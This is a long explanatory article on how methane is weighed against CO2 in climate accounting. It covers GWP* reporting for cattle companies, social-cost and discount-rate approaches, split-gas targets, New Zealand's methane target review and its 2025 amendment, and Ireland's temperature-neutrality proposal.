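Livestock businesses have shown more interest. In 2022 the head of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, an American lobby group, called GWP* the method needed "to tell the true story of methane". But few companies could calculate it, because it requires emissions data from 20 years earlier and most food companies began keeping such records only in the past decade.

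On 18 August 2026 *Frontiers in Climate* published a way around this. *New method makes dual emissions reporting available to cattle companies* (Nason, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. Its developers explain the steps in a companion guide, *The Use of GWP\* in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Accounting* (Klopatek, Thompson and colleagues). A company first separates its methane from its other gases, country by country. It then works out its share of each country's cattle methane in a chosen baseline year and assumes that it had the same share in each of the previous 20 years. This gives the history of a "shadow company", which supplies the missing figure for the GWP\* formula. The method covers only methane from living sources, so companies still count fossil methane with GWP100.

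Klopatek and colleagues tested this on an invented business that slaughters a million cattle a year in each of Australia, Brazil and the United States. The company reports both totals side by side, in millions of tonnes:

| | GWP100 | GWP* for methane, GWP100 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | 18.78 | 11.15 |
| Nitrous oxide | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| CO2 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| **Total** | **24.82** | **17.19** |
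| Tonnes per tonne of beef (carcass weight) | 28.1 | 19.5 |

The methane figure is 41 percent lower under GWP* than under GWP100, even though the formula implies that the shadow company's methane emissions rose by about 8 percent over 20 years. GWP* gives a lower figure than GWP100 for any company whose methane emissions grew by less than 20 percent over that time. This is consistent with the physics, because most of the warming from a long-established herd has already happened. But a shopper who compares 19.5 with 28.1 is unlikely to know that the lower number leaves out most of that warming.

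Klopatek and colleagues use national data so that a company can't choose a flattering history for itself. But the starting figure then depends mostly on the country and hardly at all on what the company did. Nason reports that the Australian part of the test business starts with a negative methane figure because the country's cattle emissions had fallen. A firm that opened its first Australian plant in 2015 would get the same credit as one that had spent 20 years reducing its emissions. With a 2020 baseline, the company's own records would not fully replace the estimates based on national data until 2040.

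Klopatek and colleagues say that a negative figure does not mean a company has stopped warming the planet. They compare it to a day that is ten degrees cooler than the day before but still has a temperature. Companies may not repeat this caveat in their advertising. The guide appears on the website of the Meat Institute, an American industry body whose *New Study Offers Meat Processors Practical Path to Report Methane Emissions* (2026) promoted the research as a better way to account for emissions. Klopatek owns a livestock consultancy, and one of the other developers used to work for the cattlemen's association. Three months earlier, Gustin's *Scientists Accuse Livestock Industry of Downplaying its Climate Emissions* (2026) had reported scientists' complaints that the industry was using GWP* to weaken requirements to cut methane.

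For now, a GWP* figure can only supplement the usual one, because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for company emissions, allows only GWP100. The first step, in which a company publishes its methane emissions separately, would probably help outside readers most, because anyone could then apply whichever metric suits their purpose, including one based on the cost of the damage.

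## The case for weighting by economic damage

People worry about warming because of the harm it does, such as failed harvests, flooded homes and deaths from heat. Many economists therefore argue that methane's weight should be its social cost divided by that of CO2. A gas's social cost is the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of it. If a tonne of methane does $1,500 of harm and a tonne of CO2 does $50, methane's weight is 30. A company that cuts a tonne of methane and emits 30 more tonnes of CO2 instead then leaves the total harm unchanged.

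Economists began to object to the GWP as soon as the IPCC introduced it. In *Comparing the Effects of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on Global Warming* (1990), the MIT economist Eckaus argued that adding up forcing from different years was like adding apples and oranges, because the same forcing can cost society more in one year than in another. He illustrated this with a model of an economy that must keep its forcing below a limit in each of three periods. If forcing is well below the limit in the first period but at the limit in the second, it costs nothing in the first and has a price in the second, yet the GWP counts both equally. The version that Eckaus published in 1992 concluded that the GWP could "play no role in policy making". The 1990 paper also made this criticism of the ozone-depletion potential, which had caused far less dispute.

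Schmalensee (1993), in *Comparing Greenhouse Gases for Policy Purposes*, compared gases by the damage they cause instead of the cost of meeting a limit. Schmalensee had worked on climate policy at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and saw "an old trick" in the IPCC's list of 20-, 100- and 500-year horizons. White House staff who draft memos soon learn to put their preferred option in the middle, and almost any horizon looks like a reasonable compromise between two extreme ones. Reilly and Richards (1993), in *Climate change damage and the trace gas index issue*, estimated a damage-based "exchange rate" for eight gases. They found that short-lived gases count for less when the discount rate is low, and when damage rises with the square of the temperature instead of in proportion to it.

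### From a tonne of gas to a sum of money

Estimating a social cost takes four models run in sequence. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) starts with projections of population, income and emissions up to 2300. A climate model turns the emissions into temperatures, and a damage function turns the temperatures into a yearly loss in dollars. The last model discounts future losses to the year of the emission.

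Analysts run the chain twice, once as it stands and once with a small extra release of gas in a single year. With a constant discount rate $r$, the social cost of gas $x$ is

$$\text{SC}_x=\frac{1}{m}\sum_t\frac{D_t^{\text{with release}}-D_t^{\text{without}}}{(1+r)^t},\qquad \text{weight of methane}=\frac{\text{SC}_{\text{CH}_4}}{\text{SC}_{\text{CO}_2}}$$

where $D_t$ is the damage in year $t$ and $m$ is the mass of gas released.

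A common damage function sets each year's loss at $aT^2$ times the size of the economy, where $T$ is the warming so far and $a$ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the damage. A small extra warming $\Delta T$ then adds a loss of about $2aT\,\Delta T$ times the size of the economy. An extra hundredth of a degree does twice as much harm at 3°C of warming as at 1.5°C, and it does more harm in a larger economy. This raises the social cost of CO2 more than that of methane, because CO2 released today will still be warming the planet when it is hotter and the economy is larger. The constant $a$ appears in both social costs and cancels out of their ratio.

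### The discount rate inside a time horizon

Schmalensee also showed how the damage ratio relates to the GWP. If the harm from a unit of forcing grows at a steady rate $g$, for example because the economy is growing, then under a few further assumptions the ratio simplifies to

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty RF_x(t)\,e^{-(r-g)t}\,dt}{\int_0^\infty RF_{\text{CO}_2}(t)\,e^{-(r-g)t}\,dt}$$

This is the GWP formula with gradual discounting instead of the cut-off at year $H$. Tol (2012), in *A unifying framework for metrics for aggregating the climate effect*, shows that the GWP is itself a damage weight that assumes a finite horizon, no discounting within it, constant concentrations of the gases and harm proportional to forcing.

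The result depends on the net rate, $r-g$. At a net rate of 1 percent a year, the discount factors for all future years add up to about 100, the same total as counting the first 100 years in full and ignoring the rest. The table below applies Schmalensee's formula to methane, using a lifetime of 11.8 years and the IPCC's standard curve for the decay of CO2. The GWPs for 20 and 100 years are the IPCC's, and the other two come from the same simple model.

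| Net discount rate | Methane's damage weight | Matching horizon | GWP at that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17 | 200 years | 16 |
| 1% | 27 | 100 years | 28 |
| 2% | 42 | 50 years | 47 |
| 5% | 69 | 20 years | 81 |

So anyone who chooses a horizon also chooses, at least roughly, how much to care about the future. Many economists build the discount rate from two parts. One reflects how much less harm should count just because it happens later, and the other allows for future people being richer. In a common version, the allowance for wealth equals the growth rate of income per person. If climate damage grows at the same rate, that growth cancels the allowance, leaving only the first part. Choosing a 100-year horizon then means counting harm to people 1 percent less for each year later they live, and choosing a 20-year horizon means counting it 5 percent less.

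Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, tested the link with fewer simplifications. They added 28.3 million tonnes of methane to 2011 emissions, and separately an equal mass of CO2, and calculated the extra forcing, temperature and damage up to 2500 in each case. In their model, damage rose with the square of the temperature and with the size of the economy. For each discount rate from 0.5 to 15 percent, they looked for the GWP horizon that gave the same ratio of methane to CO2 as the discounted damages.

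Sarofim and Giordano found that GWP100 matched a discount rate of 3.3 percent and GWP20 matched 12.6 percent. To test these results, they ran 972 combinations of emissions, economic growth, climate sensitivity and other inputs. The middle half of the results ranged from 2.7 to 4.1 percent for GWP100 and from 11.1 to 14.6 percent for GWP20. The rate for GWP100 is higher than the 1 percent in the table mainly because it includes economic growth. When they held the size of the economy constant, the rate fell to 1.2 percent.

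Mallapragada and Mignone (2019), in *A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics*, used a different theoretical approach and also matched a 100-year time horizon to a discount rate of about 3 percent, and a 20-year horizon to about 7 percent or more. The two studies therefore agree closely about GWP100 but only roughly about GWP20.

This gives economists a strong argument against a 20-year horizon. At a discount rate of 12.6 percent, $100 of harm 50 years from now counts as 26 cents today, whereas at 3.3 percent it counts as about $20. Sarofim and Giordano knew of no published climate analysis that used a rate as high as GWP20 implies. Supporters of the 20-year weight could answer that the speed of warming itself causes harm, which most damage functions leave out. Including that harm made little difference in most of Sarofim and Giordano's scenarios.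 In the lowest-emissions scenario, it shortened the horizon that matches a 3 percent discount rate from 94 years to 54, still well above 20.

The match between horizons and discount rates also fails for some gases. For nitrous oxide, no horizon gives a GWP as high as the damage ratio at a 3 percent discount rate. A single horizon therefore cannot correspond to the same discount rate for every gas in a treaty.

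### What the US government's figures imply

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) gave interim social costs for American agencies to use when they weighed the costs and benefits of a regulation. The EPA's 2023 report replaced the models behind them. Dividing methane's social cost by that of CO2 gives the following weights for emissions in 2020, with costs in 2020 dollars per tonne:

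| Source | Discount rate | Methane | CO2 | Methane's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency group, 2021 | 5% | $670 | $14 | 48 |
| Interagency group, 2021 | 3% | $1,500 | $51 | 29 |
| Interagency group, 2021 | 2.5% | $2,000 | $76 | 26 |
| EPA, 2023 | 2.5% | $1,300 | $120 | 11 |
| EPA, 2023 | 2% | $1,600 | $190 | 8 |
| EPA, 2023 | 1.5% | $2,300 | $340 | 7 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the interim figures imply a weight for methane almost equal to the UN's official 28. Two years later, the EPA's middle estimate implied a weight of 8, about the same as under GWP500.

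The lower discount rate explains less than half of this drop, because methane's weight still fell from 26 to 11 when both sets of figures used a rate of 2.5 percent. The EPA had also adopted new projections of the economy and emissions, a new climate model and three new damage functions, whose results it averaged. Its discount rates also decline over time, which raises the value of harm in the distant future, most of which comes from CO2. The EPA made these changes together, so the totals do not show how much each contributed.

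Methane's weight can fall even when its estimated harm rises. Between the interim 3 percent estimate and the EPA's 2 percent estimate, methane's social cost rose slightly, from $1,500 to $1,600, while that of CO2 nearly quadrupled. Under a tax equal to the social cost, a landfill owner would pay about the same for each tonne of methane as before, and the owner of a coal plant would pay far more for CO2. In a market with a single cap on CO2-equivalent, however, the landfill owner could sell less than a third as many permits for each tonne of methane captured. The ratio is enough to run such a market, but a government deciding how much to spend on methane cuts needs the social cost itself.

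The weight also depends on how much future warming is expected. *Should climate policy focus more on methane or carbon dioxide*, published in Resources, explains 2023 social cost estimates of $4,000 for a tonne of methane and $192 for a tonne of CO2, which give methane a weight of 21. The model behind them chooses the emissions path that best balances the cost of cuts against the damage they avoid. If the world instead makes no effort to cut emissions and warms by 3.7°C by 2100, the social cost of methane doubles, but that of CO2 rises to $1,200, so methane's weight drops to 7. The weight is 13 if nobody can remove CO2 from the air on a large scale, and 33 with the higher discount rate preferred by William Nordhaus, who pioneered this kind of model. The EPA expects more long-term warming than the model's best path allows, which probably explains part of the gap between the EPA's weight of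 8 and the model's 21.

### Are damage weights less arbitrary?

Schmalensee's main argument for damage weights was that people can debate their inputs sensibly. Economic theory gives no basis for choosing a 90-year horizon over a 110-year one, but people can argue about a discount rate using interest rates, expected growth and ethical principles. They can also check whether the rate is consistent with other policies. A government that discounts harm at 2 percent when it assesses a new road, but compares gases using GWP20, values the future very differently in the two decisions.

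But economists still disagree about the inputs, despite arguing over them. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, recounts the best-known dispute. In 2006 Nicholas Stern's review for the British government called for aggressive action on climate change, while Nordhaus favoured a more moderate approach. Nordhaus attributed the difference to Stern's discount rate, which was 1.4 percent, compared with 5.5 percent in Nordhaus's own model. On Sarofim and Giordano's scale, Nordhaus's rate corresponds to a horizon of 38 to 100 years, and Stern's to one well above 118 years. The damage weights implied by the US government's social costs alone range from 7 to 48, depending on the discount rate and the models used. That range is narrower than the one between GWP500 and GWP20, but still too wide to settle which weight a treaty should use.

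Critics, many of them physical scientists, object to the damage estimates. The GWP requires one explicit value judgement, the choice of time horizon, and anyone can redo the division. A social cost also requires forecasts of income and population over centuries, and a price for deaths and lost ecosystems. The interagency group ran 150,000 simulations for each gas at each discount rate, which few outsiders could check. The EPA acknowledges that its figures leave out many kinds of harm and so in effect value them at zero. Even so, Cropper, a reviewer quoted in the EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), called the agency's report a "huge advance".

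The damage estimates are uncertain. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues compared studies of how temperature affects national income, using the same climate and economic projections for each. Most of the team are EPA economists, who wrote in their own names. The estimated damage to the United States from a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2030 ranged from $10 to $64, depending on the study. Adding deaths from heat and cold raised the range to $31 to $85. These figures are far below the EPA's global estimate of $190, partly because most of the harm from American emissions falls on other countries. The interagency group had argued for counting global harm because damage abroad also affects Americans through trade, migration and political instability.

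Economists reasonably reply that much of this uncertainty cancels in the weight, which is a ratio of social costs. Doubling every year's damage doubles both social costs and leaves the ratio unchanged. Counting only American harm also leaves it unchanged if America's share of the damage stays constant over time. Uncertainty about the timing of the damage does not cancel. In Sarofim and Giordano's tests, the assumed rate of economic growth could change the damage ratio by a factor of two, and the assumed shape of the damage function could change it by a factor of 1.6.

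Their other reply is that physical metrics contain the same judgements in a less visible form. The GWP leaves out money but still treats a watt of forcing as equally harmful in every year up to the horizon. This is right, but hiding the judgements can make agreement easier. Governments with different views of the future can all sign an agreement that specifies "100 years", but they might never sign one that named a discount rate and a price for a human life. Tol similarly describes the GWP as arguably a simple and transparent version of the damage weight.

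The GWP leaves out some harms and benefits. Methane helps form ozone near the ground, which damages people's lungs, while CO2 makes the oceans more acidic and helps some plants grow. Schmalensee warned that if such effects are large, analysts must calculate the full damage from each gas. Sarofim and Giordano suggest multiplying the GWP by a separate factor to account for these effects. This seems better than shortening the horizon to make methane count for more, which would also raise the weight of other short-lived gases that do not form ozone.

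The history of the American figures is a reason not to write damage weights into a treaty. Federal agencies began regularly using a social cost of carbon in 2008, after a court ruled that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". President Trump disbanded the interagency group in 2017, President Biden restored it in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again in January 2025 and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. Within four years, the United States went from an official damage weight of 29 for methane to none, while the UN's weight stayed at 28.

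### Prices that meet a temperature limit

Other economists avoid valuing damage by taking a temperature limit as given and looking for the cheapest way to meet it. Alan Manne and Richard Richels made the best-known proposal of this kind in *An alternative approach to establishing trade-offs among greenhouse gases* (2001). In Stanford University's *Got methane*, Manne explains that he started from a limit because the price of potatoes is easy to look up, but it is "very debatable how much an otter is worth".

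Manne and Richels set a goal, such as limiting the temperature change by 2100 to 3 degrees, and used a model that divides the world into nine regions to find the cheapest way to reach it. The solution includes a price for each gas in each year, and methane's weight is its price divided by that of CO2. The weight starts low and rises as the deadline approaches. Richels (2000), in *A Multi-Gas Approach to Climate Policy with and without GWPs*, had criticised the GWP for staying the same whatever limit governments choose and however close they are to it.

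This is the economic counterpart of the GTP with a fixed target year, which gives methane a rising weight for the same reason. Tol shows that the two are the same if the limit constrains emissions in only one year, after which the temperature falls slightly. Costs then no longer affect the weight, which depends only on how much each gas warms the planet in that year.

Wiskich (2019) points out that minimising the cost of meeting a limit and balancing costs against damage lead to different price paths for methane. For example, in the interagency group's figures, methane's damage weight at a 3 percent discount rate rises from 29 in 2020 to 36 in 2050, whereas its weight under the GTP for a peak in 2070 more than triples between 2030 and 2050.

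Deriving weights from a temperature limit still involves a judgement about damage. Tol shows that it is equivalent to assuming that warming does no harm below the limit and infinite harm above it. With a 2°C limit, this would make 1.9°C harmless and 2.1°C infinitely harmful, which nobody literally believes. But governments have agreed on a temperature limit and have never agreed on a damage function, so Tol considers such a weight more consistent with the UN climate convention than the GWP. As with the dynamic GTP, the saving over GWP100 would probably be small.

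Like the GTP, these prices allow a company to cut methane in exchange for emitting more CO2, which leaves the planet warmer in the long run. Sarofim and Giordano note that no metric for exchanging single releases of different gases can keep the temperature stable.

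## The case for separate methane targets, and its use in New Zealand and Ireland

A government can avoid exchanging methane for CO2 by setting a split-gas target. Under this target, long-lived gases such as CO2 and nitrous oxide share one limit, usually net zero, while methane has its own limit in tonnes of methane. Adding nitrous oxide to CO2 still requires a weight, but this causes little dispute because the weight is the same over 20 and 100 years.

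Separate limits on methane and CO2 give a much better idea of future temperatures than one combined total. Suppose a country promises to emit no more than 30 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year from 2050. This could be 30 million tonnes of CO2, which would add to warming every year, or about 1.1 million tonnes of methane, which would hold warming nearly steady if the country had emitted that much for decades. A split-gas target shows which of these the country is promising. It also rules out trades between methane and CO2 that leave the planet warmer in the long run.

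Allen, Peters, Shine and colleagues argued for separate figures in a 2022 paper, *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets*. In *Methane science and target review* (2024), a report for New Zealand's government, Shadbolt, Frame and colleagues wrote that most scientists who actively work on comparing gases support the idea. They are not neutral judges, since Frame has co-written a paper calling combined totals "highly ambiguous" and Allen reviewed the report. But it is hard to argue against at least publishing the methane figure, since a country can do that and still keep a GWP100 target. The harder question is whether methane should also have its own target, and how strict that target should be.

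### The farm groups' statement

Livestock farmers are among the most active supporters of treating methane separately from CO2. In July 2026, FarmingUK's *Farm groups call for overhaul of livestock emissions accounting* reported that 42 farming organisations from 17 countries were urging governments to report agricultural methane separately. The campaign began in October 2025 with 33 groups from 14 countries, according to FarmingUK's *NFU joins global push to rethink methane reporting ahead of COP30*. Its supporters include the main farmers' unions of Britain and Ireland, New Zealand's dairy and beef industry bodies, and the Meat Institute in the United States.

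Their joint statement, the Split Gas Coalition's *Agricultural Organisations Across the World Call For ‘Split Gas’ Reporting* (2025), calls for separate reporting and also for split-gas pledges under the Paris Agreement, split-gas carbon budgets and split-gas product footprints. It supports metrics based on warming "where appropriate", and wants the UN to adopt the split-gas approach in the 2028 review of its reporting rules. The coalition cites Uruguay as an example of a country that already has a split-gas pledge.

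The statement is right that CO2 emissions must reach net zero to stop causing further warming, while methane emissions need only decline gradually. But a faster decline in methane would undo some past warming within decades, and whether a country "needs" to do that depends on its goals. The Split Gas Coalition says its approach leaves room for ambitious cuts in both gases. It also expects the change to lead to "policy shifts" and to open a conversation about what is "fair and achievable" for farming. The case for separate figures does not by itself establish that farmers should have to do less.

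### The exchange rate that remains

A split-gas target still implies an exchange rate between the gases, although it appears in no law. Suppose a country can meet its CO2 limit with a price of $100 a tonne and its methane limit with a price of $1,000 a tonne. It then pays ten times as much to avoid a tonne of methane as a tonne of CO2, so methane has an implied weight of 10. If the government tightened the methane limit until the price reached $5,000, the implied weight would be 50. Voters and companies would see two percentage targets and might never learn about either weight.

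Supporters can reply that nobody is entitled to trade at this implied rate, so it cannot be used to justify extra CO2. The rate can also change as costs and goals change, whereas a treaty's official weight is hard to revise. These advantages are real, but they do not address the complaint that a government can favour one industry by giving it an easy limit, and that this is harder to notice when the limits are in different units.

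In New Zealand, the implied weight varies widely even for methane, depending on its source. NEWS WIRE's *Cabinet told officials to find new emissions cuts and report back after* (2026) explains that the country's emissions trading scheme makes landfill operators hand over permits for their emissions, while farmers pay nothing for methane from their animals. The law sets a single target for methane from both sources, so the difference comes from how the government chose to meet it.

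### Where New Zealand's first target came from

New Zealand adopted its split-gas target in 2019. The law requires net zero emissions of all greenhouse gases except biogenic methane by 2050. Biogenic methane, which here means methane from farming and waste, must fall to 10 percent below its 2017 level by 2030. The original law also required it to fall to 24 to 47 percent below that level by 2050. The country emitted 1.36 million tonnes of biogenic methane in 2017, so the 2050 target would have allowed between 0.72 and 1.03 million tonnes a year.

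The range came from a table in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Researchers had used economic models to produce scenarios in which the world stayed within that limit or exceeded it only slightly. In the middle half of these scenarios, agricultural methane emissions were 24 to 47 percent lower in 2050 than in 2010.

Shadbolt and colleagues point out several problems with using these figures as a national target. The table carried a warning that the scenarios were not national strategies and "do not indicate requirements". All of the models combined New Zealand with Australia, and some added Japan and Korea. The law also measured the cut from 2017 instead of 2010, and applied it to methane from waste, which the IPCC's range did not include.

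Officials had proposed a single cut of 35 percent, near the middle of the range, with a review in 2025. Parliament left out that review and relied on more general powers to revisit the target. The 2019 range was therefore a rough guide to New Zealand's part in a worldwide effort, not an estimate of the cut that would stop the country's methane from adding to warming.

### The question for the review panel

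A later government asked for that estimate. The coalition agreement between the National and ACT parties called for a review of the methane target against the principle of "no additional warming", which lets a country's methane keep causing as much warming as it did in a base year, but no more. In June 2024 the government gave five scientists terms of reference that set 2017 as the base year. They could estimate how large a cut would hold methane's warming at its 2017 level, but they were not asked to recommend a target and could not say whether holding it there was the right aim.

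The panel used FaIR, a simple climate model that the IPCC has also used. It ran the model with the whole world's emissions, then again without New Zealand's biogenic methane, and took the difference in temperature as the methane's contribution to warming. It repeated this for a range of possible cuts, from zero to 47 percent by 2050, and for eight scenarios of what the rest of the world might do. A cut passed the test if the methane's contribution in 2050 was no higher than in 2017.

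These were the smallest straight-line cuts that passed:

| What the rest of the world does | Cut needed by 2050, from 2017 |
|---|---|
| Cuts emissions rapidly, limiting warming to 1.5°C | 24% |
| Develops unequally, with stronger climate policy | 24% |
| Follows a middle path, the closest to recent emissions | 15% |
| Keeps warming below 2°C | 14% |
| Develops unequally, with weaker climate policy | 11% |
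| Follows any of three paths with high emissions in the coming decades | 1% |

New Zealand's methane emissions were already about 1 percent below their 2017 level by 2022, so in the last three scenarios the country would only have to keep them at that level.

New Zealand can cut its methane less when other countries cut less, because methane absorbs heat only at certain wavelengths, and the more of it there is in the air, the less heat each extra tonne traps. If other countries cut their methane steeply, each tonne from New Zealand traps more heat than it did in 2017, so the country must emit fewer tonnes to keep its contribution to warming constant. Other pollutants also affect how long methane stays in the air. In one of the unequal scenarios, they make it last longer, so New Zealand needs a cut of 24 percent even though the world misses the 1.5°C goal.

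The panel's numbers agree fairly well with earlier work. A 2023 study by Barth and colleagues, funded by three New Zealand farming bodies, found that cuts of 27, 15 and 8 percent from 2020 levels were needed in scenarios with low, medium and high global emissions. A 2018 study by Reisinger, which accounted for the effect of warming on how much CO2 nature absorbs, found that the cut needed was 22 percent if the rest of the world cut its methane deeply and 10 percent if it cut moderately. Raising or lowering New Zealand's whole emissions record by 16 percent made no material difference to the panel's results, though corrections to particular decades could change them by a few percent.

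### What the science could not decide

The calculation is sound, but it depends on four choices that climate modelling cannot settle. The first is the choice to hold the warming from methane steady rather than reduce it. The IPCC says that net zero CO2 and a declining warming effect from other gases would together be enough to stop further warming, but this does not determine how much any country should contribute.

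The government also had to choose a base year, since the IPCC does not specify one, and it took 2017 from the existing law. An earlier year with less warming from methane would have required a larger cut, which is one reason critics call the approach unfair to countries with smaller herds.

The size of the cut needed depends on the date of the test. In the 1.5°C scenario, passing the test in 2050 requires a 24 percent cut, but a 10 percent cut is enough to pass in 2100. With the smaller cut, New Zealand's contribution would rise above its 2017 level for some decades and then fall back. In the scenario with the highest emissions, the later test is harder to pass. Staying at the 2022 level is enough in 2050, but even a 15 percent cut fails in 2100.

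Finally, setting a target requires choosing which global scenario to plan for. Shadbolt and colleagues conclude that a cut of about 14 or 15 percent is enough unless the world's emissions fall very rapidly. It is reasonable to expect that they won't, since emissions have been well above the 1.5°C path. But the stated purpose of New Zealand's climate law is to contribute to the effort to limit warming to 1.5°C. The panel's figure is 24 percent if that effort succeeds, so a government that plans for 14 percent is assuming it will fail.

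The economic evidence also suggests that a country should not plan smaller emissions cuts because it expects other countries to fail to make theirs. In the social cost estimates described in Resources, a tonne of methane does about twice as much damage if the world makes no effort to cut emissions. Under the no-additional-warming test, New Zealand has to make the smallest cuts in the scenarios where its methane may do the most harm, because the test measures the country's contribution to warming in degrees and ignores how much damage each fraction of a degree causes.

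### The Climate Change Commission's advice

New Zealand's Climate Change Commission, an independent body that advises the government on its targets, reached a very different conclusion. In November 2024 it recommended cutting biogenic methane by at least 35 to 47 percent by 2050. It also recommended going beyond net zero for long-lived gases, so that by 2050 the country would each year remove 20 million tonnes more CO2-equivalent than it emits. It argued that three things had changed since 2019: scientists' understanding of the effects of warming, other countries' actions, and the burden that delay would leave for later generations.

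The Commission rejected "no additional warming" as a basis for the target. RNZ's *Scientists fear weaker methane target signals wider retreat from climate action* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the principle "does not give a clear answer to target-setting based on science". If New Zealand cut methane less, it would either cause more warming overall or have to cut CO2 more steeply. The Commission estimated that each percentage point taken off the methane target would require cuts of 36 to 44 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent elsewhere.

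A split-gas target leaves this exchange rate unstated. One percent of New Zealand's 2017 methane is about 13,600 tonnes a year. Dividing the Commission's figures by this gives 2,600 to 3,200 tonnes of CO2 for each tonne of methane that the country goes on emitting every year. Collins and Frame's IPCC figure for a lasting change in methane emissions, 3,000, falls within that range. So the Commission and the review panel, which included Collins and Frame, do not seem to disagree about the physics. The panel calculated what would stop methane's warming from growing, while the Commission judged how much New Zealand should do to help limit warming to 1.5°C.

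### The 2025 amendment

In October 2025 the New Zealand government announced that it would lower the 2050 methane target to a cut of 14 to 24 percent. Parliament passed the change through all its readings on 9 December. The *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (Parliament of New Zealand, 2025) brought the new range into force on 17 December. The range allows methane emissions of 1.03 to 1.17 million tonnes a year. The minimum cut under the old law, 24 percent, is now the top of the range. The 2030 target and the net zero target for long-lived gases did not change.

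The government explained its decision in the Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025). Farming, forestry and fishing earn more than four fifths of New Zealand's income from exported goods, and the government wanted a target that farmers could meet with technology already in development. Its modelling suggested that the Commission's proposal would leave the economy 2.2 percent smaller and farm output 17 percent smaller in 2050 than they would otherwise be.

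These costs are a legitimate reason to choose a weaker target, but the modelling covered the Commission's whole package, including the removal of 20 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, and not just the methane cut. Ministers also considered a single methane target of 24 percent, which would have held warming steady in 2050 in all the panel's scenarios. The Ministry for the Environment's published summary compares only the government's range and the Commission's package, so it does not show what the 24 percent option would have cost.

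The amendment's effect on warming depends on what the government does next. The amendment lowered the midpoint of the target range by about 16 percentage points. RNZ reports that this equals more than 600 million tonnes of CO2 at the Commission's rate, and New Zealand's environment commissioner estimated that offsetting it would take about 1.5 million hectares of new pine forest, nearly 6 percent of the country. However, the Ministry for the Environment expected existing policies to cut methane by around 25 percent by 2050. If those policies stay in place and work as expected, the amendment will not change emissions. But it lets a government drop some of those policies and still comply with the law, and ministers have already ruled out a tax on methane.

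New Zealand also separates the gases less completely than its 2050 target suggests, because its five-year emissions budgets combine all gases in CO2-equivalent. If farmers cut less methane, other sectors must cut more to stay within the budget. The Ministry for the Environment acknowledged that aiming for the weak end of the range would either shift the burden to sectors in the emissions trading scheme or force the government to change the budgets. It estimated the likely shortfall in the 2031–2035 budget at about 9 million tonnes under existing plans and 18 million at the weak end. In August 2026, NEWS WIRE reported that a cabinet committee had told officials to look for further cuts in the main emitting sectors and report back after the election.

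The amendment requires another review of the methane target, with a report due by the end of 2040. The reviewers must consider the latest science on what no additional warming requires, New Zealand's progress, and whether a single percentage would be better than a range. They must also consider what New Zealand's trading partners and other countries have done about methane, which fits the panel's finding that the cut needed depends on other countries. But 2040 is late for such a review, because it would leave only nine years to make up for a cut that had proved too small. Ministers must also consider the report, but the law doesn't require them to follow it.

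No additional warming began as a coalition promise, and the law now requires reviewers to consider it. Greenpeace fears that other countries will adopt the approach, and its *NZ's controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) describes it as a way to hide emissions. That criticism fits some uses of GWP* better than it fits New Zealand's target, which openly states the size of the methane cut. The stronger criticism is that the cut is too small.

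The general election of 7 November 2026 has not yet changed the target. The final count left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority, so it needs the support of a small party, Opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026). Before the election, Opportunity promised to bring the methane target into line with the Commission's advice, which Greenpeace welcomed in *Opportunity climate policy a step in the right direction* (2026). Its demands since then seem more modest. In NEWS WIRE's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026), Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, says the party's condition for supporting a government is "largely about preserving the status quo", which means staying in the Paris Agreement and keeping the Climate Change Commission. Two of the coalition's parties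 want to change those arrangements. A deal on Wong's terms could therefore protect the Commission while keeping a target that the Commission advised against.

### Temperature neutrality in Ireland

Ireland also has a large cattle industry, but its five-year carbon budgets count methane, CO2 and nitrous oxide in one CO2-equivalent total. The first budget allowed 295 million tonnes for 2021 to 2025, and Ireland emitted a provisional 293.9 million, according to official figures quoted in *Did Ireland meet Carbon Budget 1?* (Price, 2026).

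In December 2024 Ireland's Climate Change Advisory Council proposed later carbon budgets based on temperature neutrality, which means that a country's emissions of all gases together stop adding to warming. The reasoning starts from the Paris Agreement, which sets its limits in degrees. If the aim is to stop the temperature from rising, a country with steadily falling methane emissions can meet that aim without removing enough CO2 to balance every remaining tonne of methane.

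The difference can be large. Suppose a country has stopped emitting long-lived gases but still emits 500,000 tonnes of methane a year. To reach net zero under GWP100, it must remove 14 million tonnes of CO2 every year. If its methane emissions have been falling by 0.3 percent a year, it is already close to temperature neutrality and need not remove any CO2. If they have been falling by 1 percent a year, GWP* implies that it could emit about 9 million tonnes of CO2 a year and still be temperature neutral.

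That last case shows how temperature neutrality differs from New Zealand's approach. New Zealand's 2050 target requires net zero for long-lived gases however fast methane falls, so cuts in farm methane cannot offset emissions from cars or power stations. Temperature neutrality allows this offset, but it is temporary, because the cooling from falling methane ends once methane emissions level off, while the CO2 emitted in the meantime stays in the air. A government could prevent such offsetting by also requiring net zero CO2, but its target would then be close to a split-gas target.

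Temperature neutrality also makes the size of a budget depend on a judgement that the budget does not show. Two countries could both report totals in GWP100 while one aims for net zero and the other allows for continued methane emissions, and readers could see the difference only in the reasoning behind the budgets. The Irish parliamentary committee that examined the council's proposal rejected temperature neutrality as a basis for the budgets, and a group of scientists has separately criticised it as unfair to poorer countries.

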